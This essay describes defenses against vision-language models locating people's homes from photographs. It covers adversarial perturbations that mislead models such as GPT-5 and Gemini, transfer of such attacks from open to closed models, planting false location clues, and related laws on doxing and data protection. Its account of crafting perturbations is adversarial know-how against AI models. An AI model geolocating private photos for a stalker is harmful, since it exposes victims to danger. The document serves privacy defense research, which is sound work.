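Suppose raising the i-th number in a picture by one step changes a model's score for "San Diego" by gᵢ. If each number changes by a small amount δᵢ, the score changes by about Σ gᵢδᵢ. To lower the score as much as possible, the program shifts every number by ε in whichever direction lowers it, which changes the score by about −ε Σ|gᵢ|. If all n numbers matter equally, with |gᵢ| = g, the score drops by about nεg. Random noise of the same strength raises the score in some places and lowers it in others, so most of its effect cancels out and the score changes by only about √n·εg. In a picture with a million numbers, the calculated pattern is about a thousand times as effective as the noise. Real models are not this simple,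 but the calculation explains why a faint pattern can do what only heavy noise did in DoxBench.

Calculating gᵢ requires access to the model's parameters, which companies like OpenAI and Google keep secret. Researchers therefore calculate the pattern on open models and hope that it also misleads the closed ones.

*GeoShield* (2025) describes itself as the first method to use perturbations to hide locations from vision-language models. Zhang and colleagues then tried to disrupt the model's chain of reasoning. Their program divides a picture into blocks and lists the geographical ideas each block suggests, such as "Gothic architecture". It then searches a bank of image representations for the one least like any of those ideas, and a trained network turns it into a pattern for the block. An early mistake about the architecture should then spoil the steps that depend on it. Across seven models,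 this protected 33.8% of pictures at the level of a census tract, compared with 19.4% for the best earlier method.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) alters the photograph's compressed representation inside a diffusion model, an image generator that builds pictures by gradually removing noise. This makes the change appear as slightly different textures and shapes rather than as speckles. The paper uses GeoCLIP, an open model trained to match pictures with coordinates, to determine what to alter.

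### How well altered photographs hold up

Wang and colleagues compared these methods on DoxBench's riskiest pictures, which show recognisable people at home. None of the methods had access to the closed models' parameters. The table gives the share of pictures each model placed within 1 km and, after the slash, within 25 km.

| Protection | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
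| None | 19% / 59% | 19% / 57% | 18% / 61% |
| *GeoShield* | 10% / 48% | 17% / 51% | 15% / 56% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10% / 43% | 10% / 40% | 7% / 52% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2% / 33% | 2% / 36% | 3% / 46% |

The newest method hid the street much better than the city. Gemini's median error rose only from 18 to 26 km, so a stalker would often still learn which city to search. Three evaluators rated the protected pictures above 4.85 out of 5 for both naturalness and similarity to the originals.

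*GeoShield* barely affected Claude Opus 4.5, a model released after it. A perturbation has to work for as long as the picture is online, but one that protects against every model this year may fail against a model released next year. The poster can't update a copy that a stalker has already saved.

Other defenses edit what the photograph shows, so their protection should depend less on which model is used. Wu and colleagues built a system that finds revealing details, tries to locate the picture from them, and then erases or replaces those details, adding a perturbation if necessary. It repeats this until its own model no longer identifies the right country, and it undoes any edit that changes the main subject or makes the picture too different from the original. The researchers left out pictures dominated by a famous landmark, since people who post those probably want others to know where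 they were.

The system reduced the share of pictures placed in the right city from 41.2% to 9.9%, averaged over 11 combinations of models and methods. Under GeoShield, the share was 19.7%. The system was built on Gemini 2.5 Pro but also worked against other models, lowering accuracy from 39.5% to 12.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 51.3% to 13.8% for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. On one of the picture collections, the accuracy of the commercial tool GeoSeer fell from 30.7% to 5.7%. Two people who did not know which method had produced each picture rated the overall quality of the system's pictures at 4.43 out of 5 and GeoShield's at 2.53. Some of GeoShield's pictures contained floating text or disembodied heads.

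Shi and colleagues go further and plant false clues. Their program, GeoShift, picks a distant place with a similar climate and landscape, then changes a few details to suggest that place. In one example, it gave a picture of a tall ship in San Diego an Australian flag, new lettering that mentions Sydney, and a faint watermark with a false location. These changes cut the share of photographs that GPT-5 mini located to within a kilometre from 17.0% to 2.5%, and the share for Gemini 3 Flash from 25.7% to 3.8%. Compressing or resizing the pictures, as platforms often do, did not undo the protection.

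In 65% of GeoShift's failures, the model detected that the planted details conflicted with the rest of the scene. In the other 35%, the scene was too distinctive to disguise. Allowing GPT-5 mini three guesses raised its success rate within 25 km from 9% to 27%, which could help a stalker who knows which of three cities is plausible. Moving several pictures of one street to different countries would create another problem, so Shi and colleagues propose giving them all the same false location.

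False clues can mislead people too. GeoShift's pictures score well on similarity to the original, but the scores don't capture changes such as a Californian ship now appearing to be Australian. Such a change may not matter in a selfie, but it could make a photograph of a flood or a police beating useless as evidence. A convincing false location could also lead a stalker to somebody else's street. Erasing a detail is less effective than replacing it, but it avoids adding a false location.

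These tools also need the true location in order to hide it. If they run on a company's servers, the user has to give that company both the picture and its location. Running them on the user's own computer avoids this, though with some loss of quality. When Shi and colleagues planned the edits with a small open model, Gemini 3 Flash still placed 9.3% of the pictures within a kilometre of their true location, and the edits were more visible.

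### What the law reaches

A law can apply to the person who asks where a photograph was taken, the person who publishes the answer, or the company whose model supplied it. Most doxing laws cover only publication. In Hong Kong, since October 2021, disclosing someone's personal data without consent has been a crime if the discloser intends to harm the person or their family, or is reckless about whether they are harmed. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or five if harm results. The privacy commissioner can also order platforms to remove the material.

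In December 2022, a man became the first person sentenced to prison under this law. He received eight months for posting his former girlfriend's address along with messages inviting strangers to visit her. He already knew where she lived, so better protection for her photographs would not have helped. The commissioner has reported far fewer doxing cases since the law took effect, but doxing had surged during the protests of 2019, so some of the fall would probably have happened without the law.

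The Netherlands goes further. Since January 2024, Article 285d of its criminal code has covered obtaining someone's identifying data, as well as spreading it, if the aim is to frighten them, cause them serious nuisance or seriously hinder their work. A stalker who gets an address from a chatbot for that purpose could therefore commit a crime before he goes there. Prosecutors would have to prove his purpose, and the police seldom learn about a search until he has done something else. The offence still matters when they find the search on a seized phone, because they can act without waiting for him to go to the victim's home a second time.

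In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires a course of conduct, meaning conduct on at least two occasions. The Act lists monitoring someone's internet use and spying on them as examples of stalking. It might cover a man who repeatedly locates a woman's photos as part of a wider campaign, but a single question to a model would not be enough. The Home Office announced an overhaul of stalking law in 2026, so these limits may change.

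Data protection law is more likely to apply to developers. The EU's GDPR exempts purely personal activity, but under Recital 18 it still applies to companies that provide the means for it. So a stalker may be exempt even if the company whose model he uses is not. A doxer who posts the result publicly probably loses the exemption, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that publishing on the open internet isn't a purely personal activity.

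Using these rights is harder. A woman can ask a company to erase data about her, but its model may work out her street only when a user asks, and the company may then hold no record of it except that user's conversation. She also has no reason to complain if she doesn't know that anyone asked. In the closest enforcement case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024. The American company had built a face-search database from online photographs. The fine shows that regulators don't consider public pictures free for any use, but Clearview kept a database that they could identify. No regulator is known to have fined a developer because its model located a photograph.

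California's privacy law, the CCPA, binds only businesses above certain thresholds. It is unclear whether the law's term "precise geolocation" covers a location inferred from scenery. The law also excludes much of what people have made public themselves, so a photograph on an open account may have less protection than one on a restricted account. However, the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a company's inferences about a person can be personal information even when they draw on public sources. A court would have to decide how this applies to a model's answer.

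| Law | Someone who only asks | Someone who publishes the place | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong doxing offence | No | Yes, if they intend harm or are reckless | No |
| Dutch doxing offence | Yes, with a harmful aim | Yes, with a harmful aim | Not without such an aim |
| English stalking offence | Only as part of repeated conduct | Only as part of repeated conduct | No |
| GDPR | Usually not | Usually | In principle |
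| CCPA | No | Only a business | Unclear |

PetaPixel expects it will be legally difficult to hold AI companies responsible for what malicious users do with their tools, and thinks a law like the one New York is considering would need to pass in more than one state to matter. Privacy International's call for harmonised rules addresses the same weakness. These laws still leave a gap, because most of them apply to a stalker only after he acts, and regulators have not yet tested whether data protection law covers the developer in such cases.

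### Who should carry the burden

Measures that rely on people being careful about what they post put the work on those most likely to be harmed. A woman must check her pictures for windows and street signs that could reveal where she is, while the man looking for her only needs to upload one picture. If she misses a clue, others may blame her for posting it. The burden is heaviest for people who can't easily stop posting, such as streamers who earn a living from it.

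Protecting pictures this way also takes considerable time and money. Wu and colleagues' system has a median cost of $0.32 and takes 8.3 minutes per picture. Somebody who posts five pictures a week would spend about $83 and 36 hours of processing time a year. Shi and colleagues' version would cost about $17 and take under three hours. Of the 19 people in Ma and colleagues' study, 14 posted at least three times a week, and probably few of them would wait eight minutes before each post.

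The best reply is that someone in danger today can't wait for a regulator. Offering a woman in a refuge a tool that hides her street doesn't make her responsible for being stalked, any more than offering her a lock does. She may also prefer a measure she controls to one that depends on a company's policy. Participants in Ma and colleagues' study valued its app partly because they felt more in control of their information.

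This reply justifies offering the tools, but not leaving protection to the people who use them. Platforms are better placed to do the routine work, since they handle every upload and profit from the sharing. Wang and colleagues propose that platforms apply their method before publication, with the user's consent. The method currently takes 122 seconds per picture on a powerful graphics card, so a platform applying it to a billion pictures a day would need about 1.4 million such cards running constantly. The platform could feasibly warn everyone and alter pictures only when they seem to show a home or the user asks for it.

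A platform could also extend that choice to people who appear in other users' photographs. Someone in hiding can't edit a picture on a relative's account, but the platform could let her request a blurred background or a smaller audience without having to tell the relative why.
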